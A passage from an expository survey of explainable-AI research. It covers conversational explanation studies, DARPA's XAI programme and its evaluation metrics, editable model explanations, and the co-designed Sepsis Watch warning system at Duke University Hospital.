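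In *Tell me more*, Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues (2024) extended Madumal's protocol with follow-ups that complement an explanation, replace it or check it against another. They asked 54 people to play loan applicants, and the 29 who could follow up generally gave higher satisfaction ratings. Ten of the 29 explored only two of the three groups of questions, compared with 2 of the 25 who couldn't follow up. The researchers concluded that the follow-ups had already met those ten people's needs. But the people with follow-ups spent about 18 minutes on the task, compared with about 13 for the others, so some may have stopped because they were tired of it. Without a test of understanding, we can't tell which reason is right.

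### Watching the listener

Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues proposed in 2021 that the explainer and the listener construct an explanation together, a view called co-construction. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) describes the explainer's two main activities. Monitoring means continually checking what the listener understands, for example by asking her questions. Scaffolding means adjusting the explanation and the amount of help accordingly. The explainer can't identify the gap in the listener's knowledge beforehand, because they discover it together as they talk. Co-construction in effect spreads Walton's examination over the whole conversation, whereas PEA could respond to confusion only after the user typed "Huh?"

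An explainer who monitors understanding has to know what to look for. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, including Rohlfing, 2023) distinguishes comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how". Both can be shallow or deep. One example in the paper is a short program that prints the song "99 Bottles" by repeating a verse and lowering a counter each time. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the verse repeats while the counter is above zero. Deeper comprehension would let her notice that the program will eventually print "1 bottles". With shallow enabledness she can make the song start at 77, and with deep enabledness she can rearrange the program to correct the grammar.

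Comprehension and enabledness usually develop together, but a person can have one without much of the other. Native English speakers use "I am eating" and "I eat" correctly but often can't explain the difference. Similarly, Bob may make perfect double-sided copies with little idea of what happens inside the machine. So a test of one kind of understanding can give the wrong impression of the other.

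*Leveraging Cognitive States for Adaptive Scaffolding of Understanding in Explanatory Tasks* (Groß, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that adapts to signs of understanding. Participants used a touchscreen to prepare medicines for four fictional patients. The robot described each patient's condition. One patient might choke and needed a crushed pill, while another had a sensitive stomach and needed a broken one. An eye tracker then recorded which tool the participant looked at during the second before the robot gave its instruction. A program called SHIFT used this, the participant's earlier performance and the robot's previous wording to choose how to phrase the instruction. If someone seemed attentive but mistaken, the robot said "Do not break the pill, crush it". If someone seemed overwhelmed, it hesitated with an "mhm" before telling them to crush the pill.

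Fifteen people worked with the adaptive robot and 15 with one that always gave the plain instruction. The error rate was almost 23% lower with the adaptive robot, although people tended to react more slowly. Groß and colleagues treated choosing the right tool as a sign of comprehension and making the right gesture as a sign of enabledness, but their main result combines both kinds of error. The robot also told people what to do each time, so they could get everything right without knowing why a patient needed a crushed pill.

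It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from adapting. In an earlier study, the researchers had found that instructions containing a "not" slow people down and make them more accurate, and the comparison group heard no such instructions. A third group that heard the same mixture of instructions in random order would have helped settle this.

Developers can instruct a language model to use monitoring and scaffolding. Fichtel and colleagues had 277 people learn about sleep, black holes or the board game Quarto from Llama 3.1, a model released in 2024. Some people used a version whose instructions defined both activities and told the model to use them, while others used a version with basic instructions. The first version tested people's prior knowledge more often, and people rated it as more co-constructive (4.1 out of 5, against 3.7). But they answered 74.6% of the comprehension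 questions correctly, against 75.1% with the basic version, and scored 69.5% on enabledness, against 67.0%. Neither difference was significant.

When people said they were lost, which happened in only 14 dialogues, the model's explanations on average became simpler for sleep and black holes but more complicated for Quarto. Llama 3.1 is far behind current models, which may well do better with the same instructions. Still, the study shows that people can notice an explainer's efforts to adapt without learning more as a result.

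Purpose-built software has done better. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) describes a program that explains board games and uses the listener's feedback to estimate her knowledge, expertise, mental workload, attentiveness and cooperativeness. Its designers reason that an inattentive listener needs to hear the same thing again, while an attentive one who is still confused needs a rephrasing or a comparison. In an online study, the researchers compared the program with a version that didn't adapt and another that tracked only the listener's knowledge, and found that adapted explanations led to better understanding. Earlier comparisons of adaptive and fixed explanations had given ambiguous results, according to *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (2023).

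### Whether machines should explain as people do

All this work takes human conversation as its model, which may not suit machines, because their reasons may look nothing like a person's. In Walton's account, Arlene can help Bob because she can simulate his thinking and both of them know how photocopiers normally behave. A neural network that combines thousands of inputs shares no such background with its user. Reducing its computation to the one or two causes people expect to hear could produce a fluent account of reasoning that never took place. The user might then have no more questions and even pass an examination on the false account.

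People may also talk to machines differently. Hardly anyone argued in the chatbot transcripts that Madumal and colleagues collected. But the Ticket to Ride players did argue with what they believed was software, so the chatbots may just have given people little worth arguing about.

A reasonable reply to the main objection is that developers can take the form of the conversation from people and its content from the model. In *What do you base that conclusion on?*, Berman (2026) studied medical experts explaining their judgements and laypeople discussing AI-assisted personality assessments. Both groups often supported a claim with one premise and left another unsaid. For example, someone who hears "your score is lower because you missed a payment" will supply the premise that missed payments lower scores. Berman developed a way to generate such incomplete arguments from generalised linear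 models, which are fairly simple and widely used predictive models, so that the inferences they invite are true of the model. Orthopaedic surgeons at a design workshop found the explanations informative and could interpret them correctly.

The lender's formula suits this approach because a missed payment always lowers the score by 10 points. In a neural network, a missed payment could lower one applicant's score and raise another's, depending on the other inputs. The same sentence could then be true of the first applicant but still lead her to infer a false general rule. To prevent this, developers would need a faithful account of what the network computes, which a dialogue protocol can't provide.

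## DARPA's explainable AI programme: measuring satisfaction and understanding

From 2017 to 2021, DARPA funded research on explaining neural networks and other machine-learning systems that people can't read the way they could read MYCIN's rules. The researchers also had to test their explanations on people, which the designers of MYCIN and PEA had not done. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's output. Its examples are an intelligence analyst who must decide which of a program's recommendations to investigate, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route. DARPA wanted such users to understand these systems, manage them effectively and trust them only when they should.

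Eleven teams from universities and companies built the systems. Some modified neural networks to learn features a person could recognise. Others used models with a more readable structure, or ran experiments on a finished model to infer a simpler one that behaved similarly. A twelfth team, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and advised the others on measuring whether their explanations worked.

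The Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the programme, planned to compare four conditions. Users would do a task with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and a control group would use a leading system that couldn't produce explanations. Comparing the same system with and without explanations isolates their effect, and partial explanations can show which component helped.

The first formal evaluations took place in autumn 2018. Two later rounds were planned, with time before each for the teams to revise their systems and the psychologists to refine their model of explanation. In the first round, each team picked its own test problem, which makes it hard to compare results between teams.

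In the presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the programme's manager, Turek (2021), counted 12,700 participants in the user studies. That is a lot for this field. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that developers often don't test their methods on people at all. But 10,800 participants worked through the experiments unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. So most of the evidence probably doesn't come from analysts or vehicle operators.

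According to Turek, people preferred AI systems that explained their decisions over those that didn't. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse.

In one study, a team from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a program's diagnoses of collapsed lungs by showing radiologists similar examples. The radiologists could then predict the program's answer better than they could tell whether the patient had the condition.

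### What the psychologists measured

Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller, Gary Klein and colleagues published their measures in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) and revised them in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). They define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale has seven statements, such as "From the explanation, I know how the [software, algorithm, tool] works" and "This explanation [...] has sufficient detail". Other statements cover whether the explanation seems complete, is useful for the user's goals and shows how accurate the system is. After working with the system, users rate each statement on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

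The psychologists also wrote a checklist for researchers who had not built the system, using nearly the same statements. These researchers judge an explanation without a user's task in mind, so they may approve one that users later find useless.

All seven ratings reflect the user's own opinion, which the illusion of explanatory depth can distort. Researchers therefore also need to test the user's mental model, the internal picture used to predict what the system will do.

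*Measures for explainable AI* lists eleven ways to investigate a user's mental model. In a prediction task, the user sees new cases and says what the system will do. The researchers recommend also asking how confident she is and why, since a correct prediction may be a guess. In a teach-back task, she explains the system in her own words, and in a "glitch detector" task, she looks for errors planted in an explanation. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) mentions a study in which participants had to explain why an AI system might fail. Interviews and think-aloud sessions can reveal more than predictions, but they leave researchers with long transcripts to analyse.

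A rating is not enough to measure trust either. According to *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, an explanation should increase trust only where the trust is justified. If an explanation makes people trust a bad system more, a higher score on a trust scale is a sign of harm. Researchers also have to check whether users accept the system's correct outputs and reject its mistakes.

Finally, they can measure task performance, or how well the user and the system do the job together. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites an argument that studies of human-AI teams should rely on this measure alone, because users' opinions and tests of their mental models are poor predictors of whether explanations help the team. That may be right for a fixed task, but it may not hold when conditions change.

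### A satisfied analyst who is wrong

Suppose a program looks for trucks in aerial photographs. It measures the dark patch formed by a vehicle and its shadow, and labels the vehicle a truck if the patch is at least 10 metres long. The rule works well around noon because shadows are short, so a 5-metre car makes a patch of about 5 metres and a 12-metre truck makes one of about 12. To explain each label, the program displays a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output, in this case the vehicle and the ground right beside it.

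An analyst goes through 20 photographs taken at noon. The program labels every vehicle correctly and the colour is always in a sensible place, so she concludes that it recognises trucks by their shape. On the satisfaction scale, she agrees strongly with three statements and somewhat with the other four. If strong agreement counts as 5, her average is 4.4 out of 5.

A researcher then asks her to predict the program's labels for ten new photographs of cars, five taken at noon and five in the late afternoon, when each car has a 7-metre shadow. She predicts "car" for all ten. But the afternoon patches are 12 metres long, so the program labels those five cars as trucks. She gets 5 out of 10, no better than tossing a coin. The heat map was faithful, because the pixels it highlighted did determine the label, but it didn't show that only the length of the patch mattered.

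If the researcher had tested her on only noon photographs, she would have scored 10 out of 10 with the same false belief. She would also do excellent work until someone gave her pictures taken later in the day. Her trust in the program is justified for noon photographs but not for evening ones, and a single rating can't show that difference.

A good test of understanding therefore needs cases in which a user with a likely misconception would predict the system's behaviour incorrectly. To find such cases, a researcher has to know how the system works and what users tend to believe about it. Developers usually know more about the first and users about the second, so they have a reason to design the test together.

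### EQUAS: from heat maps to editable explanations

EQUAS (Explainable Question Answering System) was a project by Raytheon BBN Technologies and several universities. It began with programs that answer questions about pictures. The team planned to link parts of a neural network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so the program could explain that an object was a bicycle because it had both. Users would also see heat maps, similar cases from the training data and reasons for rejecting other answers.

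Ferguson, Batra and colleagues (2021) report in *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* that such fixed explanations had mostly positive but limited effects. In one experiment, people learned to tell similar birds apart, such as the eared grebe and the horned grebe. When they chose the wrong species during training, one group received no explanation, another saw a heat map of what had influenced an image classifier, and a third saw a counterfactual explanation. The counterfactual explanation marked a small region in a photograph of each species, chosen so that replacing the region in one photograph with the region from the other would push the classifier towards the other species.

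Everyone then had to identify new birds from memory. Those who had received no explanation got 71.1% right, compared with 74.3% for those shown heat maps and 78.8% for those shown counterfactuals. The explanations helped people identify birds, but the test didn't measure how well they understood the classifier, since someone can learn which small feature separates two grebes without knowing when the classifier confuses them.

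Another experiment did test people's understanding of a system. The team studied a question-answering program's successes and failures and wrote a short guide to them by hand. According to the guide, the program was almost always right when the answer was a sport, an animal or a location, and almost always wrong when it had to read letters or numbers. It usually got "how many" questions right if the answer was two, and sometimes if it was one. For all other questions, the team advised people to use their judgement and told them that the program was right slightly more often than not.

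About 200 people saw this guide each time they predicted whether the program would answer a question correctly, and about 200 others made the same predictions without it. Those with the guide were right 63.9% of the time, and those without it 61.4%. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to one extra correct prediction in 40. The guide covered when the program would fail but not why. That would have been enough for this test if people could apply it, but this was harder than it sounds because they had to guess the right answer to a "how many" question before they could tell whether the rule applied.

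Other teams in the programme were getting better results when users interacted with explanations, according to the preprint of *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium*. This prompted the EQUAS team to let users edit an explanation, in effect explaining something back to the system, and to make the system act on the edits.

The team's early trials of interaction had mixed results. In one, a program had to follow written directions through a building. It displayed its five most promising routes, and a person picked the one they thought best matched the directions. On a measure of how closely the chosen route followed the directions, the program scored 60.2% alone and 69.0% with a person choosing. Always choosing the best of the five would have scored 84.6%.

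In another trial, the system had to learn to recognise a new type of object, such as an unfamiliar aircraft, from a single picture. Users saw five features and tried to pick one that the system should count as evidence against the object. They picked a helpful feature 38% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but their wrong choices did so much harm that the system hardly improved. A different version let users mark distinctive parts of the picture, such as a wing tip, and then correct which parts the system treated as similar. People who knew something about the underlying system seemed to do better than online workers.

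Ferguson and colleagues conclude that interaction makes explanations considerably more useful. The route experiment supports this for performance, but neither trial tested whether users understood the system better as a result. The researchers noticed that users formed their own imperfect mental models of the system and acted on them. These models could be a benefit of interaction or a source of the errors.

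### Letting users rewrite the rules

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested both understanding and model accuracy in *Editable XAI*. They recruited 43 people aged 19 to 30 through a university mailing list and gave them three tasks: predicting whether someone had a high income, whether a house was expensive and whether a patient had heart disease. A neural network made the predictions, and a decision tree (a flowchart of questions such as whether the house was older than a certain age) explained them. The tree's predictions matched the network's about 97% of the time.

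Fifteen participants could only read the tree. Another 14 could write their own, which then replaced the AI's reasoning, and the last 14 could also ask the AI to improve what they had written. This third version, CoExplain, converts the user's tree into a neural network that gives the same answers. It stores each threshold in the tree, such as an age of 40, as a number in the network, which training can adjust. Training minimises a total of three penalties:

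total = error on the data + λ₁ × disagreement with the user's predictions + λ₂ × difference from the user's tree

The last term counts how many parts of the tree someone would have to add, remove or change to turn one version into the other. Users set λ₁ and λ₂ with two sliders, which control how far the AI may depart from their rules to fit the data better. They can then accept all or some of its suggestions.

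Before each task, all participants studied a guideline tree based on one part of the data. The researchers had deliberately trained the original network on another part, so its reasoning conflicted with what they had just learned. Participants then predicted the AI's output for 20 cases, first without the explanation and then with it. The table gives the share of correct predictions with the explanation, followed by the accuracy of the resulting model on both parts of the data.

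| | Income | House price | Heart disease | Model accuracy, original data | Model accuracy, guideline data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 77.1% | 61.9% | 74.4% | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Edit alone | 87.5% | 89.6% | 92.8% | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edit with AI help | 91.9% | 87.6% | 93.9% | 69.9% | 75.7% |

People who could edit the rules predicted the AI much better than readers did. Even without the explanation in front of them, they were right more than 80% of the time on every task, compared with between 60% and 67% for readers. Users' ratings of their own understanding were consistent with these results. On a scale from −3 to +3, people who could edit the rules rated their understanding of the AI's decisions at 1.7 when editing alone and 1.4 when editing with AI help, compared with 0.3 for readers.

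But the groups were predicting different AIs. Participants who wrote their own rules had to predict a system that now followed those rules, and one said she knew the rule well "because I created it". Readers had to learn unfamiliar rules that contradicted the guideline. Chen and colleagues suggest that people remember material better when they produce it themselves, which may well be part of the reason. The researchers could have separated this effect from the advantage of having a familiar model by giving some readers a tree that another participant had edited.

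Editing lowered accuracy on the data for which the developers had trained the original network, by 19 percentage points when people edited alone and by 9 with AI help. Accuracy rose on the guideline data, though the overall difference between the groups there was not statistically significant. The edited models therefore matched what participants had learned, and whether that is an improvement depends on whether they had learned the right thing. TEIRESIAS let medical experts correct MYCIN, but most participants here were not experts in heart disease. In an earlier study with 14 students, one said that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic.

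AI help recovered about half of the lost accuracy and cut the average editing time from 7.2 minutes to 3.4. It also taught some people about the data. One was surprised that the AI ignored age, but eventually accepted that age wasn't a strong factor. But another was confused when the AI suggested swapping age and cholesterol. The trees had at most four levels, so it is unclear whether people could edit a model with hundreds of rules.

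### What professionals wanted explained

The DARPA teams had generally assumed that users wanted explanations. In *Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), the programme's psychologists describe interviewing 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, including former military personnel and scientists in government and industry. The researchers turned the answers into a "Stakeholder Playbook", which lists what people in different roles want explained, whom they need to contact and what developers should be careful about.

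Only about half of the 18 said that they always wanted explanations, or needed better ones than they had received. Several didn't care how a system worked. When people did want to know more, they often asked what data the developers had trained the system on, whether that data was biased and whether it resembled their current cases. They were also more interested in how a system worked in general than in why it had made a particular decision, although most XAI research had concentrated on single decisions.

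People's roles affected what they wanted, but less consistently than the researchers had expected. Developers wanted access to people experienced in the work the AI was meant to support. Programme managers wanted vendors they could trust, and trainers needed to teach users how a system fails and misleads. But nearly all participants had held more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same thing. For example, users and policy analysts might both need to know about unusual cases in which a system becomes unreliable. Some users also wanted technical detail that developers tend to assume only developers need.

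Many participants needed to explain a system to somebody else. One described having to give a commander an answer while admitting that he didn't know how the system had reached it. To avoid this, he would "poke around", changing one input at a time to see what happened, or do his own analysis and compare the results. Half of the participants said that they or others in their position worked out their own explanations. The researchers therefore recommend that developers let users explore a system and give them exercises with errors to find. The exercises would also show whether users had understood the system.

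The sample was small and came from the researchers' professional contacts. Four participants described themselves as end-users, but none worked mainly as one at the time, so the study is better evidence about experienced technical staff than about frontline users. The study recorded what participants said they needed but did not test whether it would help them.

Participants often got their best explanations from other people. The man who had to brief commanders had worked on a few projects where he could sit next to a developer, go through examples slowly and ask "a lot of dumb questions". He found this very helpful but knew it often wasn't realistic. The researchers suggest a more modest version, in which every system comes with a way for users to send questions to its developers. Developers could also learn from these questions what to change, which they can't do from an explanation built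 into the software unless someone collects users' reactions to it.

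## Sepsis Watch: a hospital warning system developed with the clinicians who use it

Some of the professionals in the DARPA interviews got their best explanations by sitting next to a developer. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, doctors and nurses had regular contact with developers for two and a half years while they built Sepsis Watch together. This warning system can't explain its individual predictions, and its developers decided not to attempt such explanations.

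Sepsis is an abnormal inflammatory response to infection that can make organs fail. It kills more hospital patients in the US than any other condition. Prompt treatment helps, but doctors have no agreed definition of sepsis, and experts reviewing the same case often disagree about whether the patient has it. About one in five people admitted to Duke develop sepsis, and about one in ten of those die there.

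Members of the Sepsis Watch team describe the project in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). An earlier warning system at Duke had failed. For some high-risk patients it produced more than 100 pop-ups a day, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. In 2016 a group of front-line doctors proposed another attempt.

The doctors changed what the developers set out to build. They thought most failures happened after someone had recognised sepsis, because staff didn't complete the treatment. US hospitals must report how often they follow SEP-1, a treatment protocol with dozens of steps in the six hours after detection. Much of Sepsis Watch therefore tracks whether staff have done each step. The doctors also chose to start in the emergency department, where more than 40% of cases emerged.

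### From a risk score to a phone call

The developers trained the model on about 42,000 hospital stays at Duke. It uses each patient's age, medical history, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. Staff check vital signs and run laboratory tests at irregular times, so one part of the model, a Gaussian process, estimates the values in between and how uncertain they are. A recurrent neural network, which processes data in sequence, then uses these estimates to calculate a risk score. The score is meant to be the probability that the patient will meet Duke's definition of sepsis within the next four hours, and the model updates it every hour.

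The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* gives the window as 12 hours. It explains that the team wanted a short window because a warning three days ahead about a patient who looks healthy would leave doctors unsure what to do.

Clinicians reviewed patients' charts to decide which scores should count as high risk, and the team chose scores above 60%. About 20% of the patients with those scores had sepsis. The score therefore isn't a patient's actual chance of sepsis, since more than 60% of those patients would then have had it.

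The Sepsis Watch app shows each patient as a coloured card. Black means the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, and red, orange and yellow mean high, medium and low risk. A nurse from the rapid response team, which looks after patients who suddenly get worse, watches the cards on an iPad in another part of the hospital. For every black or red card, the nurse phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. Only the doctor can diagnose sepsis. If the doctor decides to treat it, the nurse uses the app to track the treatment and follows up on any missing steps. The emergency doctors never see the app and learn of its warnings only through the nurse's phone calls.

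Clinicians shaped this arrangement before and after the launch in November 2018. They proposed the phone call because so many staff had ignored the pop-ups. They also chose which clinical information should appear beside each risk level, and two of the nurses reviewed successive versions of the screen. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) report in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* that the developers replaced a continuous score with the coloured categories to make the risk easier to take in. After interviewing users, the developers gave nurses more room for comments and made the lines tracking a patient's risk over time less prominent. They also stopped requiring a call when the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

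### Trust without individual explanations

Sendak and colleagues had several reasons for not trying to explain each score. Doctors routinely use laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, provided they know how often the results are wrong. They also treat illnesses whose causes nobody fully understands, which is what a team member meant by calling the human body a black box. The recommended treatment for sepsis is the same whatever caused it. The team also doubted that users could reliably understand how this kind of network gets from its inputs to its output.

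The comparison with laboratory tests is helpful but incomplete. A test for lactate, a substance that often builds up in the blood during sepsis, measures one thing, and a doctor can learn what else raises lactate. The Sepsis Watch score combines many measurements, so a doctor who disagrees with it has less idea where to look for a mistake.

The team tried to earn trust through its working practices instead of explanations. Doctors and developers defined the problem together and tested the model on Duke's own patients, where it detected more cases early than the other methods they tried. Developers trained nurses one to one during shifts. A committee of doctors, nurses and technical staff met monthly to discuss complaints and change the workflow. The developers remained responsible for the system after the launch and had a 55-inch monitor in their office showing the app and the model's output.

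The developers and clinicians wrote a one-page "Model Facts" label, inspired by the labels on medicines. It gives the model's name and version, who developed it, what data it uses and what it predicts. It also reports how well the model performed on past patients, what staff should use it for and when they should not use it. The model is meant to identify patients who need a closer look, not to diagnose them. The label warns against using it in intensive care without further evaluation, because the developers had not trained or tested it there. It also warns that accuracy is uncertain for patients who have sepsis more than once during a long stay. It advises hospitals to test the model on their own data first, and to stop using it if staff raise concerns or its performance gets worse. The label also states that the model's output does not include reasons for a high score.

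The label reports performance as an AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it. The AUROC was 0.88 on a random sample of past patients and 0.94 on emergency visits from a later period. These are good results, but AUROC does not measure how many warnings are false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are about to develop sepsis, and a model flags 16 of them and 64 of the other 980. The model separates the two groups well, but 64 of its 80 warnings are false. A doctor deciding how seriously to take a call needs to know that only one warning in five is right.

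The label covers much of what the professionals in the DARPA interviews had wanted to know, such as where the training data came from and when a system becomes unreliable, but it doesn't explain why the model flagged a particular patient.

### What nurses said when doctors asked why

Sandhu and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors, starting four months after the launch. One nurse said that doctors wanted to know why the system rated a patient as high risk when the patient didn't look septic, and that she couldn't tell them. Another nurse, Dina Sarro, described the same problem in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

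The nurses used details from the patient's record when they called doctors. Before calling, they read the complaint, medical history, test results and notes, a step the designers had not planned. One nurse said that in a typical call she tells the doctor the patient came in with a cough, mentions the lactate test and antibiotics already in the record, and asks whether the doctor is thinking of sepsis. She includes such details to show that this is not a "cold call".

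The nurses also learned how to make their calls welcome. They grouped patients from the same area into one call, avoided shift changes and asked whether it was a good time. Most of the nurses had no working relationship with the emergency doctors, some of whom were afraid that ignoring a warning could get them sued. The new system had disrupted how nurses and doctors dealt with each other, and the nurses had to mend the relationship tactfully enough for doctors to listen. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and argue that organisations often overlook and undervalue such work.

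When the doctor asked about the model, the nurse explained the patient's condition using the patient's record. Nobody knew whether the model had based its score on the same information. She might mention a cough when the score had risen because of a change in heart rate. The cough could still be a sound reason to examine the patient, but as an explanation of the score it was a guess. Neither she nor the doctor could check it by questioning the model, which health workers could later do with the conversational explainer TalkToModel.

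Whenever one emergency doctor ordered blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, a call from Sepsis Watch followed within the hour. The doctor concluded from this that the model gave the cultures too much weight. Nobody tested this theory in the interviews, but if it is right, the model was partly reflecting the doctor's own suspicion of an infection. A nurse who then cited the cultures as a reason for concern would be presenting that suspicion as new evidence, whereas MYCIN would have identified the doctor as the source.

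Sendak and colleagues conclude that a model's outputs don't need explanations but clinical decisions do, and that connecting the two takes considerable work. At Duke, most of that work fell to the nurses. Some felt uncomfortable calling with so little information and waited for more to appear in the record, which used up part of the time an early warning is supposed to save.

### Whether trust would reveal an error

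Sendak and colleagues define trust as a belief that the system is appropriate and accurate. People can believe this of a bad system, especially if they know and like its developers. The nurses at Duke trusted Sepsis Watch more than the emergency doctors did. They also had more contact with the developers, who gave them figures on the programme's success. Three of the eight nurses interviewed had helped to develop the system, compared with one of the seven doctors.

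The two groups also saw different mistakes. One nurse trusted the system because flagged patients later arrived in her cardiac unit. But most patients with false alarms would not have gone there, so she saw mainly the system's successes. A doctor remembered two patients who had gone to intensive care without any call, and several false alarms about people with chronic lung disease. Neither could judge the system's overall accuracy from these experiences.

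The team could reply that it didn't rely on anyone's impressions. It ran the system silently for three months before the launch, with only four clinicians watching. The monthly committee reviewed individual cases in which staff had missed or mistreated sepsis. An outside board monitored safety, and the clinical team discussed switching the system off if care didn't improve. Observations during the pilot suggested that clinicians trusted the model too much at first and became more cautious with experience. Explanations don't guarantee against error either, as the example of the invented analyst with faithful heat maps showed.

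This reply works well for errors common enough to affect the overall figures. It is weaker when a model regularly misses one small group of patients, because nobody will notice unless someone analyses that group separately. Explaining a single score could sometimes expose such a problem, for example by showing that the model gave no weight to an important symptom.

The interviews don't show how much doctors would have trusted the system if it had explained its predictions, because Duke never tried a version that did. Some doctors said they needed to know why and how the model had reached its prediction. Several also asked to hear about cases they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught, which would have been evidence about its accuracy rather than its reasoning. Even doctors who didn't trust a warning said they watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. That may be about the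 right amount of trust, since the warnings are only meant to prompt a second look.

### Better figures, and what may have caused them

Staff followed the treatment protocol much more often after the launch. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports preliminary results from William Ratliff, who helped lead the system's introduction. Compliance averaged 28% from 2016 until shortly before the launch, and rose to 63% in the last quarter of 2018 and the first of 2019. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Intrapreneurs 2025* (2025), Sepsis Watch has increased compliance by 89% since 2018 and reduced observed-to-expected mortality (deaths divided by the number expected given how ill the patients were) by 27%.

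These figures can't show how much of the improvement was due to Sepsis Watch. *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, lists 32,003 patients and no comparison group. Anything else that changed at the hospital over the same period could have contributed.

The study design also could not separate the effect of co-design from that of the model, because the two were introduced together, along with nurses who followed up on unfinished treatment, which the doctors had considered the main problem from the start. One emergency doctor described becoming more alert to sepsis and "just waiting for their call". Regular calls from a well-informed nurse might have improved treatment even with a mediocre model.

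It is also uncertain how much compliance helps patients. Ford (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed 17 observational studies and found no moderate- or high-level evidence linking SEP-1 compliance to sepsis mortality. The fall in mortality at Duke is therefore more interesting than the rise in compliance, but it is harder to attribute to the system.

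In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 205,005 past emergency department visits at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.96 across the sites, so the model can predict sepsis well in hospitals whose staff didn't help to build it. The study didn't examine whether those staff would trust the warnings or act on them.

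By contrast, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found that the accuracy of a widely used commercial model varied considerably between four US health systems, which supports the Model Facts label's advice to test locally.

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine-learning alerts, compared with about 60% under standard care. The trial measured the effect of the alerts. To measure the effect of co-design, researchers would have to give the same model to many hospitals and let staff at only half of them shape how it was used.

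### Care staff who wanted help with wording

Researchers in Germany heard different requests from nursing staff. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) interviewed six home-care workers with various qualifications and language backgrounds during their normal shifts, and watched them work. One worker said that untrained staff often hesitated to document anything and needed help with phrasing and justifying what they wrote, which can serve as evidence in an audit. Others wanted explanations that sounded like advice from a colleague and concerned the patient in front of them. During busy periods they wanted only the main point, but would accept more detail on a quiet evening shift. Some staff avoided documentation for fear of making mistakes in German.

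None of the six said they wanted to know how an algorithm worked, whereas the doctors at Duke did ask why the model had flagged a patient. This difference may be due more to the situation than to the profession. The Duke doctors had a warning that contradicted what they saw and had to decide whether to act on it. The German researchers studied needs for explanation across everyday care tasks, where staff had less reason to ask about a model's reasoning. Six people from one research partnership are also too few to show what nursing staff in general want.

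Both groups of nurses also had to justify something to another person, a doctor on the phone or an auditor reading the file, and wanted reasons that made sense in terms of the patient's care. Meske and colleagues propose that generative AI could supply such reasons. But some of the German staff felt more confident after a short, confident explanation even when they didn't fully understand the system, so a wrong explanation could persuade them in the same way.

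The researchers therefore distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to the user, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its result. Software may leave out details, but it must not present a reason as decisive if the model didn't use it. If a language model took over the Duke nurses' calls, it could easily read the record and list good reasons to suspect sepsis, but it would have to make clear, as Sarro did, that these were not necessarily the reasons for the score.

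## Designing explanations with analysts, watchstanders, plant operators and scientists

Duke's clinicians helped to build a warning system whose individual scores nobody could explain. In three other projects, researchers worked with police analysts, Coast Guard staff and pulp-mill operators on the explanations themselves. A fourth project studied scientists who rarely used the AI software their institute had written for them. Several of the scientists got stuck long before they got far enough to use an explanation.

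### What a police search leaves out

Pan is a prototype program that answers typed questions about information in a police database. *What are you thinking?* (Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the researchers designed it by interviewing analysts, who gather and interpret information for criminal investigations.

They began by asking four analysts with at least five years' experience to each recount a memorable case. One described the kidnapping of a vulnerable man. A witness had seen someone bundle him into a car, but nobody knew the motive, so the investigators looked into his associates, any previous convictions and his phone records.

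The researchers turned such accounts into questions that a program could answer. They divided each question into parts using a model by Gary Klein, one of the psychologists in the DARPA programme. In Klein's model, experienced people such as fire commanders decide quickly because they recognise cues and know from them what to expect, what to aim for and what to do. When an analyst asks who the victim's associates are, the cue is the victim's name, the goal is to find people he knows, the expectation is that he knew his kidnappers, and the action is to search for people connected to his name. The researchers also recorded why the analyst wants the answer (to find possible suspects) and what she will use it for (to start inquiries about them).

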